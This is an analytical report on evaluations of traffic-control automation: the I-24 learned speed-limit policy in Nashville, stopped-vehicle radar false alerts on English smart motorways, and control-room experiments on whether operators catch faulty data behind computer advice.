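To test the warnings, Zhang and colleagues used I-24 MOTION, a set of 276 high-definition cameras on 4.2 miles of the same road. Software follows individual vehicles in the video, and the researchers used the vehicles' paths to map speeds in each lane for every 4 seconds and every 0.02 miles. They then simulated a car entering each lane every 15 seconds and moving at the mapped speeds. The test covered seven westbound gantries from 6 to 10 am on 15 weekdays in June 2024.

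A driver needed a warning if the car fell below 30 mph before the next gantry. The warning counted as successful only if the gantry showed 30 mph as the car passed under it, so 40 or 50 mph counted as a miss. A warning counted as false if the gantry showed 30 mph but the car stayed above 40 mph until the next one.

The researchers compared the learned policy with the older rules, and radar data with camera data:

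| Algorithm | Data used to set limits | Data used to judge them | Needed warnings given | Warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Radar | Radar | 98.0% (approximate) | 8.0% (approximate) |
| Learned policy | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Older rules | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy | Cameras, average of all lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned policy | Cameras, each lane separately | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

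The system missed 2% of the warnings that drivers needed when its speed limits were checked against the radar, and 11.4% when the same limits were checked against the cameras.

The radar test overstates the system's success rate because the same data determine both the speed limits and the list of warnings that drivers needed. Suppose 100 drivers run into slow traffic, but the radar registers it for only 90 of them. The system warns 88 of the 90 and none of the others. The test leaves out the other ten drivers and gives a success rate of 88/90, or 98%, when the true rate is 88%. Any data artefact that hides a queue would have the same effect. A false queue would also inflate the rate, because the system would post 30 mph and the test would count this as a success.

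However, the radar test gave a higher rate of false warnings, 8.0% instead of 1.6%. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. One likely reason is that traffic often slows briefly between two radars, or for less than the averaging period. A correct warning of such a slowdown would look false in the radar data. Part of the difference may also come from the approximate method the researchers used to calculate both radar figures.

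The camera results support the learned policy over the older rules, since it gave 14 percentage points more of the needed warnings with about the same share of false warnings. The comparison isn't perfect, because the older rules only ran in the background while the learned policy controlled the signs, so drivers could respond only to the learned policy's limits.

The last two rows are less convincing because those tests used the camera data both to set the limits and to judge them, the same flaw that makes the radar result too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues use these rows to argue that more detailed data would raise the share of needed warnings given from 88.6% to 94.0%. Better data very likely do help, and the flaw probably has a smaller effect here because the cameras miss much less. Measuring the gain properly would require a third source of data.

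All the tests took place in the morning rush hour, when queues are common and a 30 mph sign is likely to be right. At night, queues are rare and sensor faults could cause a much larger share of the warnings, so the false-warning rate of 1.6% cannot be applied to those hours. The results also do not separate limits based on measured speeds from those based on interpolated speeds. The system logs its input speeds and posted limits every 30 seconds, so the researchers could compare the two groups if the logs also recorded which inputs were interpolated.

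The same researchers measured how fast the system reacts to unexpected congestion. They marked 546 events by hand on radar speed maps from January to June 2024. On average, the learned policy lowered the limits less than a minute after an event started, while the older rules took 2.15 minutes. The control room logged 337 of the events, on average more than nine minutes after they started.

This test also depends on the radar data that the system uses as input. It leaves out congestion that the radars missed, and the clock starts when slow traffic appears in the data, which may be some time after the crash. The 209 events with no record could be congestion that nobody reported or patterns that existed only in the data, and it is hard to tell which. The comparison between the two algorithms is sound, because both received the same data. The lead over the control room is also real in many cases,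 but its exact size is uncertain.

### Crash figures

Zhang and colleagues compare crashes in the year before and the year after variable speed limits began on 20 June 2023. They count the system as active when the nearest gantry showed a limit below its maximum. Because there were no variable limits in the earlier year, they ran that year's radar data through the algorithm to estimate when the system would have been active.

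| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| System inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Sum of both | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

A secondary crash results from an earlier incident, such as a collision at the back of the queue. The researchers call all these results preliminary. Their abstract reports a 26% reduction in the crash rate without showing the calculation, but the figure matches the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. The number of crashes on the road hardly changed, so the 26% does not describe a fall in that number.

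Traffic grew by 6.6% over the same period, so a stable total may still be an improvement. But crashes during active periods fell only from about 221 a year to 190, and chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in eight. The size of the fall also depends on how accurately the old radar data show when the system would have been active. If the simulated system reacted earlier or later than the real one, some crashes would move from one row to the other without any change in safety. *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), a separate University of Tennessee study, found the old radar data too limited to represent earlier traffic fully and used probe data for its before-and-after comparison.

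The year after is also mostly a test of the older rules. The learned policy ran for only 104 of its 366 days.

Crash records also have gaps. Castro and Barbour compared about five months of crashes visible to the MOTION cameras with official records. The control room's database contained 56% of them, the police-based database contained 45%, and 36% were in neither. Zhang and colleagues counted crashes in the control room's database, so if the control room now records a larger share of crashes, as Castro and Barbour report, their figures for the year after will look too high and could hide part of any improvement.

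Other evaluations cover different periods and use different records. The earliest, a presentation by the State of Tennessee (2023), compares the first two months with the same weeks of 2022. The table shows the change in each type of crash.

| Evaluation | Period after the change | Total | Rear-end | Secondary | Serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of Tennessee | June to August 2023 | −25% | – | – | – |
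| Castro and Barbour | June 2023 to December 2024 | −7% | −10% | – | +6% |
| Castro and Barbour, learned policy only | March to December 2024 | −16% | −23% | – | +11% |
| Gu and Han | From June 2023 | – | −14.0% | −13.8% | −18.1% |

Castro and Barbour count only primary crashes, meaning those that did not result from another incident. The most relevant result is the 16% fall under the learned policy, which is too large to be due to chance. But crashes also fell by 18% in the first three months, before the learned policy, and by only 1% in the following winter under the older rules. These swings suggest that weather, roadworks and other changes on the road affect the totals, so the policy may not account for all of the 16% fall.

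Comparing Interstate 24 with neighbouring roads partly addresses this. Castro and Barbour compared crashes in the year from July 2023 with the yearly average for the previous two and a half years. Crashes rose by 13% on nearby stretches of Interstates 65 and 40 and fell by 2% on Interstate 24. This is better evidence that the whole package of measures, including the signs that close individual lanes, helped. It does not isolate the effect of the learned policy, which ran for less than four months of that year.

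Rear-end crashes, which a queue-warning system should reduce, fell in both later evaluations. The halving of secondary crashes is less well supported, since Gu and Han found a fall of only 13.8%. The evaluations differ on whether serious injuries rose or fell. Castro and Barbour's numbers are small, with 30 serious-injury crashes under the learned policy compared with an average of 27 in the same months of 2021 and 2022. Gu and Han note that the state keeps crash data in several databases and that nobody has fully reconciled the differences between them.

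The signs may also slow traffic more than necessary. Gu and Han found that peak-hour congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer. They think cautious settings are a likely cause, though traffic also grew.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary, *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), reports that the system reduced crashes on the corridor by 14%. That figure appears to cover only the periods when the system was active, which excludes more than half of the crashes.

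## False alerts and automatic signs on England's motorways

A regulator in England publishes test results for a radar system that detects stopped vehicles and automatically puts warnings on motorway signs. The radar works alongside MIDAS, the older system that lowers speed limits when it detects a queue.

### How MIDAS detects a queue

MIDAS relies on slow vehicles staying over a detector for longer. A car 5 metres long covers a point on the road for 0.18 seconds at 100 km/h and for 1.8 seconds at 10 km/h. An algorithm called HIOCC (for "high occupancy") uses occupancy and speed in each lane to detect traffic that is stationary or nearly so. It then triggers a 40 mph limit at the queue and limits of 50 and 60 mph further upstream. A loop stuck in the "on" state gives the same occupancy as a car parked on top of it.

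The first version of automatic control could not recognise queues. Rees, Harbord and colleagues (2004), in *Speed-control and incident-detection on the M25 controlled motorway (summary of results 1995-2002)*, describe how the Highways Agency, which then ran the motorways, started in August 1995 with limits that followed a timetable. The limits often didn't suit the traffic, and drivers complained. From September, the system lowered the limit when the number of vehicles per minute passed a threshold. But few vehicles pass a loop in a standing queue, so the count fell below the threshold and the limits went up while drivers were stuck. Drivers complained again, and the agency added speed to the rule in February 1997 and introduced HIOCC that October. Many drivers then thought that the 40 mph signs were causing the queues, so the agency ran a publicity campaign to explain them.

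Rees and colleagues also warn that one faulty loop site can produce unsuitable speed limits and faults at three consecutive sites can leave some gantries without queue warnings. Sites on this part of the M25 were typically 500 metres apart, so three failures in a row leave 2 km between working sites. A queue growing at 15 km/h takes eight minutes to cover that distance.

Rees compared data from the loops at several places on the M6 with a video survey to find out how accurate the loops were, and checked whether makes of equipment differed. The video provided an independent record of the traffic, as the cameras did in Nashville.

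The later design standard for MIDAS is stricter about missed queues than about false alarms. The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges' *Detection on the Motorway and Trunk Road Network* (2018) requires detectors to catch at least 90% of the events that should trigger a HIOCC alert, but lists the permitted rate of false detections as "not defined". It acknowledges that "phantom" incidents waste road capacity and traffic officers' time. The algorithm itself must trigger correctly in 99.9% of cases, but this requirement assumes perfect input data and so doesn't cover errors caused by a stuck loop.

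### Radar for stopped vehicles

MIDAS detects a broken-down car only if a queue forms behind it, and on a quiet road at night there may be no queue. The danger is greatest on all-lane-running motorways, which are smart motorways where the hard shoulder has become an ordinary traffic lane. Between 2010 and 2012, Highways Agency analysis found that vehicles stopped in a lane would pose a greater risk on these roads outside peak hours. Trials of stopped-vehicle detection followed on the M25 and M62, and by September 2022 National Highways had installed radar on every existing all-lane-running motorway.

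The radar tracks moving vehicles and raises an alert if one stops in a lane or an emergency area. If the vehicle is in a lane, the software automatically displays "Report of obstruction" on signs upstream. This wording is as cautious as the text operators use for an unverified report from the public. An operator then uses a camera to look for the vehicle, closes the lane if necessary and sends traffic officers.

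When MIDAS has set a 40 mph limit, the software suppresses radar alerts from that stretch, because the many stopped vehicles in a queue would flood the control room with alerts. But if a stuck loop triggered the limit on a free-flowing road, the software could also suppress the alert for a car that had broken down there.

National Highways requires the radar to detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles, to do so within 20 seconds, and to keep false alerts below 15% of all alerts. It told the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), that these figures partly reflected what the technology could achieve. National Highways' risk assessment estimated that a radar meeting these requirements would cut the risk from a vehicle stopped in a lane by 51.8%.

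### Three false alerts for every real one

ORR's *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2022) gives results for 17 stretches of motorway, known as schemes. For each scheme, testers compared 24 hours of alerts with camera recordings. Nationally, the radar detected 67.5% of stopped vehicles, and 74.8% of its alerts were false. The share of false alerts ranged from 63.8% in the South East to 83.5% in the Midlands.

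Together, the two national figures mean that for every 100 vehicles that stopped, control rooms received about 68 correct alerts and 200 false ones, and no alert for the other 32 vehicles. An operator who checked every alert would find nothing to act on three times out of four. If false alerts occurred independently of each other, about one in 18 runs of ten alerts would be entirely false, or one in six in the Midlands. Real runs of false alerts were probably longer, because a fault that National Highways calls "mirroring" could generate hundreds of alerts in a short time.

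ORR warned that so many false alerts could reduce operators' and drivers' confidence and lead to real alerts being missed. Operators were already falling short of their target of classifying 95% of alerts within 90 seconds. Between April and August 2022, they classified fewer than 70% in that time.

According to National Highways, the testers' count of false alerts included alerts for vehicles that had stopped but needed no help, such as those in a queue or those that soon drove on. Under the standard, an alert is also false if it gives the wrong carriageway or a position more than 25 metres out, even if a car is standing nearby. The 74.8% therefore includes both radar errors and correct detections that were of no use to an operator. The difference hardly affects an operator's workload, but it matters to engineers because better radar software can remove phantom vehicles, while alerts from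 queues need better suppression.

The percentage also does not show how many alerts an operator must handle. ORR's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2023) compares 1,719 radar alarms from two control rooms, over two 24-hour periods, with the records of the signs. That is an average of at least 430 alarms per control room per day, or about one every three minutes. If three quarters of them were false, staff in each room would have to dismiss more than 300 a day. The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges says an authority can also limit the number of false alarms per control room per shift, which would reflect the workload better than a percentage.

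Of the 1,719 alarms, 97.1% changed a sign. This shows that the link between radar and sign works, but a false alarm that changes a sign also counts as a success in this check.

### How rare events produce false alerts

Even a good sensor can produce mostly false alerts if it is looking for something that seldom happens. Let S be the number of vehicles that stop in a day, d the share of them that the radar detects, and F the number of false alerts. Then:

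share of false alerts = F / (F + d × S)

Suppose 100,000 vehicles use a stretch of motorway in a day and five of them stop. The radar detects 80% of these, so it raises four correct alerts. It also raises an alert for 12 moving vehicles. It classifies 99.988% of the moving vehicles correctly, but 12 of its 16 alerts, or 75%, are false.

Detecting more of the stopped vehicles would barely reduce the share of false alerts. If the radar found all five, the share would still be 12/17, or 71%. To get the share below 15% with four correct alerts a day, the radar would have to raise fewer than 0.71 false alerts a day, or about one for every 140,000 vehicles. One way to do this is to wait longer before raising an alert, to make sure that the vehicle has stopped, but then the warning comes later.

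The share of alerts that are false also depends on how often vehicles stop. With the same radar and the same 12 false alerts, it would be 94% on a stretch where one vehicle stops per day and 27% on one where 40 do. A higher percentage in one region therefore does not prove that its equipment is worse. The equipment in the Midlands may well have been worse, however, because the radar there also detected the smallest share of stopped vehicles, 59.6%.

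### The software fix and the 2023 tests

National Highways responded with software changes that improved the radar's performance and filtered out repeated alerts from queues. It first tried the changes on parts of the M1, M6 and M20, where ORR reported that the radar detected 91% to 97% of stopped vehicles and that 1% to 10% of alerts were false. By 14 June 2023 the new software was running on the other all-lane-running motorways.

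In a letter to National Highways, *Performance of stopped vehicle detection systems on smart motorways*, ORR's chief executive urged caution about the results because they came from only three sites and National Highways had changed its test method (Larkinson, 2023). Tests of 21 schemes between June and October gave similar results. The table compares the results of these tests with those published in 2022.

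| Region | Stopped vehicles detected, 2022 | 2023 | False alerts, 2022 | 2023 | Average seconds to alert, 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 78.3% | 93% | 67.2% | 3% | 43.1 | 10.8 |
| North West | 74.0% | 87% | 71.1% | 4% | 15.7 | 15.3 |
| Midlands | 59.6% | 88% | 83.5% | 8% | 56.5 | 13.9 |
| South East | 73.4% | 91% | 63.8% | 4% | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| Yorkshire and North East | 79.6% | 76% | 70.2% | 13% | 64.8 | 9.7 |
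| National | 67.5% | 89% | 74.8% | 6% | 47.6 | 12.2 |

Yorkshire and the North East had far fewer alerts than the other regions and the highest share of false ones. The formula would predict this for a place where few vehicles stop, but with so few alerts, the high share could also be due to chance.

The two years are not directly comparable. In 2023 National Highways left out alerts from outside the radar's defined coverage area and any that the camera recordings could not fully verify. When ORR asked for proof that the software, and not the new method, had improved the results, National Highways applied both methods to data from the three trial sites from before and after the software change. All three measures improved under both methods. ORR did not publish the figures, as the trade publication Highways Magazine pointed out, but ORR staff visited a control room and saw far fewer false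 alerts than a year earlier. The software very probably helped, but the fall from 74.8% to 6% does not measure by how much.

### What the unverified alerts could hide

Of 3,850 alerts in the 2023 tests, National Highways classed 3,286 (85%) as unverified. In most of these cases, the nearest camera was probably working but pointing elsewhere. An operator may have turned it towards the vehicle after the alert, so the recording doesn't show when the vehicle stopped. In other cases, the camera may have turned to show a vehicle driving off or an empty road. An empty road could mean that the alert was false or that the vehicle had already left. On the M20, more than half of the verified stops lasted less than 135 seconds.

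ORR described the remaining 564 cases as alerts. According to Highways Magazine, ORR corrected this in its third assessment, saying that they were stopped-vehicle events, including some for which the radar raised no alert. The number of verified alerts therefore has to be estimated. If the radar detected 89% of the 564 vehicles, it raised about 502 correct alerts. If 6% of the verified alerts were false, about 32 were false. The total is then about 534 verified alerts, which leaves about 3,300 whose status is unknown.

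The true share of false alerts was between about 1% (32 of 3,850), if every unverified alert was correct, and 87%, if every one was false. Neither extreme is likely, but the published 6% narrows the range only if the verified alerts resemble the unverified ones. The network as a whole met the 15% limit only if no more than about one in six of the unverified alerts was false. Most of the forecasts for silent sensors in Los Angeles could not be checked either.

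Including the unclear cases would inflate the detection rate. Operators turn cameras towards places with an alert, so the recordings contain many vehicles that the radar detected and few that it missed. Suppose that 100 vehicles stop and the radar detects 70. If cameras show all 70 but only five of the other 30, a test that counts everything on camera gives a detection rate of 70/75, or 93%, instead of 70%. Counting only stops that began on camera removes this bias.

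The sample then depends on where cameras usually point. About 80% of the tested stops were in emergency areas, where a stopped vehicle is normal and in less danger. This could understate the share of alerts that are false, which is lower where stops are common. In live lanes, where stops are rarer and each alert matters more, the share may be higher.

ORR asked whether the results held for live lanes. National Highways replied that the radar had detected 89% of stopped vehicles both there and in emergency areas, and had met the 20-second average in both. This is reassuring about missed vehicles, but only 112 of the tested stops were in live lanes, so the true detection rate there could plausibly be between 83% and 95%. The reply did not cover false alerts.

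ORR recommended that National Highways analyse the unverified alerts instead of discarding them. The control rooms already have some of the information, because operators classify alerts as they arrive. Their judgements are less certain than a full recording, but they cover many more cases. National Highways could publish the share of alerts after which operators found a vehicle, found nothing or could not tell. These figures would show how often staff look at an empty road.

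### Schemes that fell below the minimum

ORR's third assessment had results from only 12 schemes, because roadworks for new emergency areas had shut down much of the equipment elsewhere. Highways Magazine reports that the national detection rate was 89% in 2023 and 86% in 2024. The samples contained 564 stops in 2023 and 476 in 2024, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

Four of the 12 schemes were below the 80% minimum: junctions 13 to 16 of the M1 (69%), junctions 18 to 20 of the M62 (71%), junctions 13 to 15 of the M6 (74%) and junctions 6 to 8 of the M56 (78%). Highways Magazine reports that ORR advises treating results for single schemes with caution. That advice is right, because the samples average about 40 stops per scheme, and a radar that truly detects 80% of stopped vehicles could score anything from 67% to 93% in a test of that size. But the M1 and M6 schemes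 had also failed in 2023, with 76% and 78%. Two failures in a row are harder to put down to chance, and a good national average doesn't help drivers on those stretches.

In 2024 the radar raised the alert within the required 20 seconds for 91% of the stopped vehicles it detected. As Highways Magazine notes, this percentage leaves out vehicles that it never detected. The radar detected 86% of all stopped vehicles that year, so it detected 78% of them within 20 seconds (0.86 × 0.91). In 2023 the equivalent figure was 82% (0.89 × 0.92). ORR's first assessment defined the detection rate as the share of events reported within the performance limits, including the time limit. By that definition, the network narrowly missed the 80% minimum in 2024.

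A radar can also stop covering part of the road without anyone noticing. National Highways designs each scheme so that the radars cover at least 95% of the lanes and emergency areas, but in 2023 ORR found no reliable process for checking that they still do. If bushes grew in front of a radar, the control room would get no warning. The operator would get no alerts from that stretch, just as if no vehicle had stopped there.

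National Highways recorded 2,331 radar faults in the data it gave ORR for 2023. It fixed 65.4% of them within the required 48 hours, but the average fault lasted 5.3 days. The system was still available 99% of the time on average, above its 98% target. This national average can hide long local failures, because a month's failure on one of 21 equally weighted schemes lowers the annual figure by only 0.4 percentage points. The president of the AA, a motoring organisation, told Highways Magazine that the system on junctions 10 to 12 of the M62 had been out for almost a month.

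### Speed cameras that enforced the wrong limit

A false "Report of obstruction" message delays most drivers slightly and makes them trust the signs less. A wrong speed limit can lead to a fine and penalty points, because cameras enforce the variable limits on smart motorways. In December 2025 National Highways disclosed that such cameras had been wrongly activated about 2,650 times since 2021.

The cause was a mismatch in timing between signs and cameras, not the detectors or forecasts. For example, if a sign changes from 40 to 60 mph but the camera keeps enforcing 40 for a few seconds, it will record a driver legally doing 55 as speeding.

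The fault came to light after a driver challenged a case. It had caused fewer than two wrong activations a day for about four years. There were 6.3 million settings a month in the control rooms, so this was at most about one wrong activation for every 100,000 settings. Routine statistics would hardly show anything that rare. ORR reported that the enforcement cameras were available 97% of the time in the year to August 2023, while the fault was present. That figure measured whether the cameras were working, and a camera that applies the wrong limit still counts as working. To find the fault, someone would have had to compare when each sign changed with when its camera did.

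On the M25 in the 1990s, too, complaints from drivers helped reveal that the speed limits were wrong. But drivers complain mainly about errors that they notice and that affect them. A speeding notice gives them a date, a place and a reason to object. A driver who passes a false obstruction message may assume that the obstruction has already cleared, and one who gets no warning of a queue may never learn that a sign should have been lit.

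## Tests of whether operators notice faulty data

Operators are better placed than drivers to catch such errors because they have cameras and can compare several sources, but they first have to notice that something is wrong. The European STEP project (Short Term Prediction), which ran from 2011 to 2013, asked control rooms what they needed from traffic forecasts and then showed forecasts to operators. A few years later, a doctoral student in Birmingham tested whether people notice faults in the data behind a computer's advice.

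### What control rooms wanted from a forecast

Finer, Tampere and Frederix (2012), in *User Requirements*, collected questionnaires from 15 traffic control centres. Four in five centres were optimistic that short-term forecasts could help with congestion. All 14 that answered a question about accuracy agreed, eight of them strongly, that accuracy would influence whether they used forecasts.

Only four centres had experience with forecasts, and all four were at least partly dissatisfied. One had tested a tool outside live operation and given up on it, partly because it was poor at predicting the consequences of an incident. The centre considered such predictions the most useful thing a forecast could provide.

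Most centres wanted forecasts 30 to 90 minutes ahead with an accuracy of around 80%, but Finer and colleagues note that the centres generally did not explain what they meant by this percentage. It could mean that a forecast journey time of 30 minutes should never be more than six minutes out. It could also mean that four forecasts in five should be right, in which case the fifth could miss a queue completely.

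The questionnaire offered four ways of displaying forecasts: a coloured table, a coloured map, a window for one selected road, and alerts for abnormal conditions. The map and the alerts were the most popular. None of the four options showed how reliable a forecast was, so the answers do not show whether operators would have wanted that information.

### Forecasts in a Dutch control room

The project's live trial took place in the Dutch national traffic control centre in Utrecht. *Netherlands Pilot of Short Term Predictions* (Van Hinsbergen and Zuurbier, 2013) describes the trial. Both writers worked for Fileradar, the company that wrote the software. The trial had plentiful data, from 1,856 detectors on 900 km of road, or about one every 500 metres.

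The screen showed two maps side by side, with current speeds on the left and an animated forecast on the right. The current speeds were partly calculated, because the software used an earlier form of the method by Treiber and colleagues to fill the gaps between detectors. Controllers saw a smooth band of colour along each road. A later version of the animation played 40 minutes of history followed by 20 minutes of forecast. Its clock changed colour where the forecast began, so controllers could tell when they were looking at a forecast, but no layer on either map showed how reliable it was.

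To make a forecast, the software identified queues, adjusted the road's capacity in a traffic model until the model reproduced them, and then ran the model forward. This worked well for a single queue behind a single bottleneck. Around Utrecht, queues often spill back across junctions and run into each other, and the software could not handle them. If a faulty detector had reported a queue that did not exist, the software would presumably have adjusted the model to reproduce it and forecast how it would develop.

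Van Hinsbergen and Zuurbier divided the roads into short cells and counted those where the forecast and the measurements disagreed about whether there was congestion. They compared 16 one-hour forecasts from one typical evening peak with a baseline that predicted no congestion anywhere. At the height of the peak, the baseline was wrong in about 1,500 cells. The forecasts mostly did better, but their errors grew quickly from the first minutes and occasionally exceeded the baseline's. Speed forecasts also beat the baseline for most of the evening, until the end of the peak, when the software predicted too much congestion.

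The baseline is easy to beat. A fairer one would have assumed that current queues stay the same, as controllers could by looking at the left-hand map. The count also gives a missed queue the same weight as a false one.

Controllers considered only the first 15 minutes of the forecast good enough, but the trial showed that they needed at least 20. The developers had cut the delay in displaying data from 7 minutes, but even data on current traffic still reached the screen 3.5 minutes late. Some of those 15 minutes had therefore probably passed before anyone saw the forecast.

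### Trust and the end of the trial

The managers and road-authority staff who planned the trial decided to show forecasts without advice on what to do. They argued that controllers had to trust the forecasts before they could trust advice based on them. The controllers were sceptical from the start, having seen many new tools before.

After the trial began, controllers pointed out cases in which the forecast had failed, so they could evidently recognise at least some bad forecasts. Because the detector network was dense, a controller who saw a forecast for half past five could look at the left-hand map at that time and see what had happened. On a road without detectors, both maps would show calculated speeds, so a wrong forecast might appear correct.

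At a planning meeting, staff had also said they would appreciate daily accuracy reports. The software's change log lists none. Such reports would have let controllers judge the forecasts on more than the failures they happened to notice.

By the end of the trial, nobody was using the tool. The control centre's managers thought it very likely that staff would have kept using it if the forecasts had been good enough. Van Hinsbergen and Zuurbier conclude that only the quality of the forecasts still needs to improve, but the trial can't establish this, because the centre introduced live camera images during the same months. These took up space on each controller's nine screens, and some controllers put the forecast behind other windows. The tool was also offline for seven weeks in the middle of the trial. The account gives no figures for how often anyone looked at the tool.

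Finer, Van Vuren and colleagues (2013) write in the *STEP Project Evaluation Report* that the forecasts were operational for five months, but the dates in the pilot's own account add up to about ten weeks online. The project also built a test system for South West England, but no control room used it in operation. The evaluation found that developers knew too little about how data quality affects forecast quality. The Utrecht trial was unsuited to answering that question, which would have required a trial on roads with few detectors or one in which the researchers deliberately withheld data.

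### The control room in Grenoble

SPEEDD, a European research project that began in 2014, planned to add forecasts and automatic control to the ring road south of Grenoble. *User requirements and scenario definition* (Canudas de Wit, Bellicot and colleagues, 2014) describes the 130 magnetic sensors under the road surface at 19 places, which report every 15 seconds. In normal operation their readings were accurate to within 4%, but some sensors temporarily had very large errors, and a breakdown could leave a place without data for hours, days or weeks.

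If a sensor calculates no speed in a 15-second period, for example because no vehicle has passed, the database records a speed of −1. Unlike a zero, this cannot be mistaken for a standing queue, but every program that uses the data must treat −1 as a code for a missing speed. In one sample record, the slow lane has a speed of 82 km/h and the fast lane has −1. A program that averaged the two would report 40.5 km/h on a nearly empty road.

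Morar (2018), in *Coping with Unreliable Automation*, studied the control room while designing screens for SPEEDD. During one visit, software that detects obstacles in camera images raised several alerts about a maintenance crew's vehicle at the roadside. The operators had known about the work in advance but had no way to enter this in the software. They usually checked the camera only the first time an alert came from a particular place. This saves time on repeated alerts, but a real obstacle that appears later in the same place could go unchecked.

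The traffic lights on the slip roads followed a fixed timetable, and operators could only turn them on or off. SPEEDD was to adjust them automatically, which would give operators the new job of spotting errors in the sensor data and in the software's calculations. Morar based three experiments on this job.

### Checking the advice but not the data

In the first experiment, the screen had four panels. One showed the computer's advice for the lights on a slip road, or ramp, with buttons to accept or challenge it. Another graphed the number of cars waiting on the ramp and the rate at which the lights let them through. The other two showed a road map and a diagram of all the ramps.

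Participants could tell from the graph what the right advice was. The computer should recommend a higher rate if many cars were waiting and the rate was low, a lower rate if few cars were waiting and the rate was high, and no change otherwise. Participants were supposed to accept the advice only if it followed these rules and all four panels showed the same ramp. Panels that showed different ramps simulated a fault in the data, such as advice calculated for one ramp appearing next to the graph for another.

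Each participant completed 32 trials, eight for each combination in the table. The last column shows how someone would respond if they compared the advice with the graph and ignored the ramp numbers.

| Panels show the same ramp | Advice fits the graph | Correct response | Response without checking the ramps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Accept | Accept (right) |
| Yes | No | Challenge | Challenge (right) |
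| No | Yes | Challenge | Accept (wrong) |
| No | No | Challenge | Challenge (right) |

Three traffic managers from the Grenoble control room made two mistakes in 96 trials, scoring 97%, 100% and 97%. Of the 16 students whose results counted, three did as well as the managers and 13 scored lower. These 13 checked the advice but not the data behind it. They easily recognised advice that did not fit the graph, but were right in only about one trial in eight when the advice fitted the graph and the panels showed different ramps.

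Their overall scores don't show how complete this failure was, because someone who never looked at the ramp numbers would still be right in 24 of the 32 trials (75%). Those 24 include the eight trials in which both the advice and the data were faulty, since that person would challenge the advice without noticing the fault in the data. Only the trials with plausible advice and faulty data show who was checking the data.

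Morar also recorded the eye movements of seven students, two of whom had matched the managers' scores. These two divided their time about equally between the graph, the map and the diagram, while the other five spent much longer on the graph. Yet in most trials both groups looked at all or nearly all of the panels, so the weaker students had usually looked at the conflicting ramp numbers. Eye-tracking data showing that an operator looked at a warning is therefore weak evidence that the operator took it in.

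One explanation in the thesis is that the students expected the computer to fail at the harder job of choosing a rate and assumed it would get the easier job of selecting the right ramp correct. Another is that they stopped looking for errors once they saw that the advice matched the graph. Radiologists make a similar mistake when they find one abnormality on an image and overlook a second.

A simpler possible explanation is that some students forgot or misunderstood the rule about ramp numbers, since they had only two practice trials and no feedback to correct them. With a score of one in eight, people seem more likely to have skipped the check than to have tried it and found it difficult. If so, training might largely solve the problem in this task.

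An operator would need the check that the students left out to notice the failed detector at km 1. If the software fills in 70 km/h and recommends a limit of 70, the recommendation matches the speed on the screen. Comparing the two can reveal an error in the recommendation, but not that the software filled in the speed. The students could find the fault by comparing four ramp numbers, whereas the operator's screen may show nothing to check the speed against.

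### Asking people to explain their answers

In the second experiment, 23 students chose a rate themselves as well as seeing the computer's advice. Morar analysed the 19 who had attempted all the conditions. Each condition had 16 trials, and the conditions differed in three ways:

- the computer was reliable in either 25% or 81% of trials
- its advice appeared either before or after the student's own answer
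- students either gave only an answer or also had to select a reason for it.

At the end of each trial, students chose either their own answer or the computer's as the final one. Nobody told them how reliable the computer was or whether they had been right.

On average, the students coped well with bad advice. They answered correctly in 90% of trials when the computer was reliable in only a quarter of them, and in 94% when it was reliable in 81%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But individual results varied widely when the advice was unreliable, and the thesis suggests that some students could not judge the computer's reliability.

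Seeing the advice first did not make students more likely to copy it. This is mildly reassuring for control rooms, where advice usually appears before an operator has formed an opinion. But the students had the necessary data on the screen and nothing else to do. An operator with several incidents to handle may be more tempted to accept the computer's advice.

Requiring students to give a reason raised the median time per trial from 6.0 to 9.5 seconds without improving accuracy, although it was expected to make them more careful. When the computer was mostly reliable and answered first, the median score fell from 100% to 94%, or one more mistake in 16 trials. Some students said they had treated the form as a separate task. A road authority that makes operators tick a reason before they accept a speed limit may therefore slow their decisions and get a neat record of reasons without improving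 their checks.

The experiment again included trials with simulated sensor faults, but the results combine these with trials in which the advice was wrong. They do not show whether students who had to give a reason paid more attention to the data.

### A faster screen

The third experiment compared two screen layouts, using 24 people with no experience of traffic management. They had to lower the ramp's rate if it was high and the main road was congested, and raise it if it was low and the ramp had a long queue. The computer's advice was right in 20%, 50% or 80% of trials.

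The older layout showed the ramps' rates and queues in a window below the map, and participants had to request the camera image. The newer layout put this information next to each ramp on the map and showed the camera image automatically.

| Measure (median) | Older layout | Newer layout |
|---|---|---|
| Total time per trial | 14.3 s | 10.1 s |
| Time before opening the answer form | 7.1 s | 2.6 s |
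| Time to select and submit an answer | 5.9 s | 7.0 s |
| Correct answers | 95% | 90% |
| Usability score out of 100 | 50 | 77.5 |

Participants were clearly faster with the newer layout and preferred it. The difference in correct answers between the layouts could be due to chance. With the newer layout, the median share of correct answers fell from 95% when the advice was mostly right to 85% when it was mostly wrong. With the older layout, it did not fall significantly. Morar suggests that integrating so much information could make people complacent. This is possible, but a significant effect with one layout and not the other does not prove that the layouts differ. The result is still a reason to test whether people miss errors when using a screen, as well as how fast they are and whether they like it.

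All the faults in this experiment were in the advice. The panels never showed different ramps, so the experiment did not test whether the newer layout would have helped the students who missed that fault in the first experiment. Placing related data together makes them easier to compare, but a single combined map can hide a conflict between sources if the software resolves it before drawing the map.

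### Did participants learn how reliable the advice was?

Morar concludes that people are sensitive to a computer's reliability even if nobody tells them how they are doing. The main evidence is how often participants agreed with the computer. In the second experiment, the median agreement rates were 25% and 81.25%, exactly the shares of trials in which the computer was reliable. The third experiment gave similar results.

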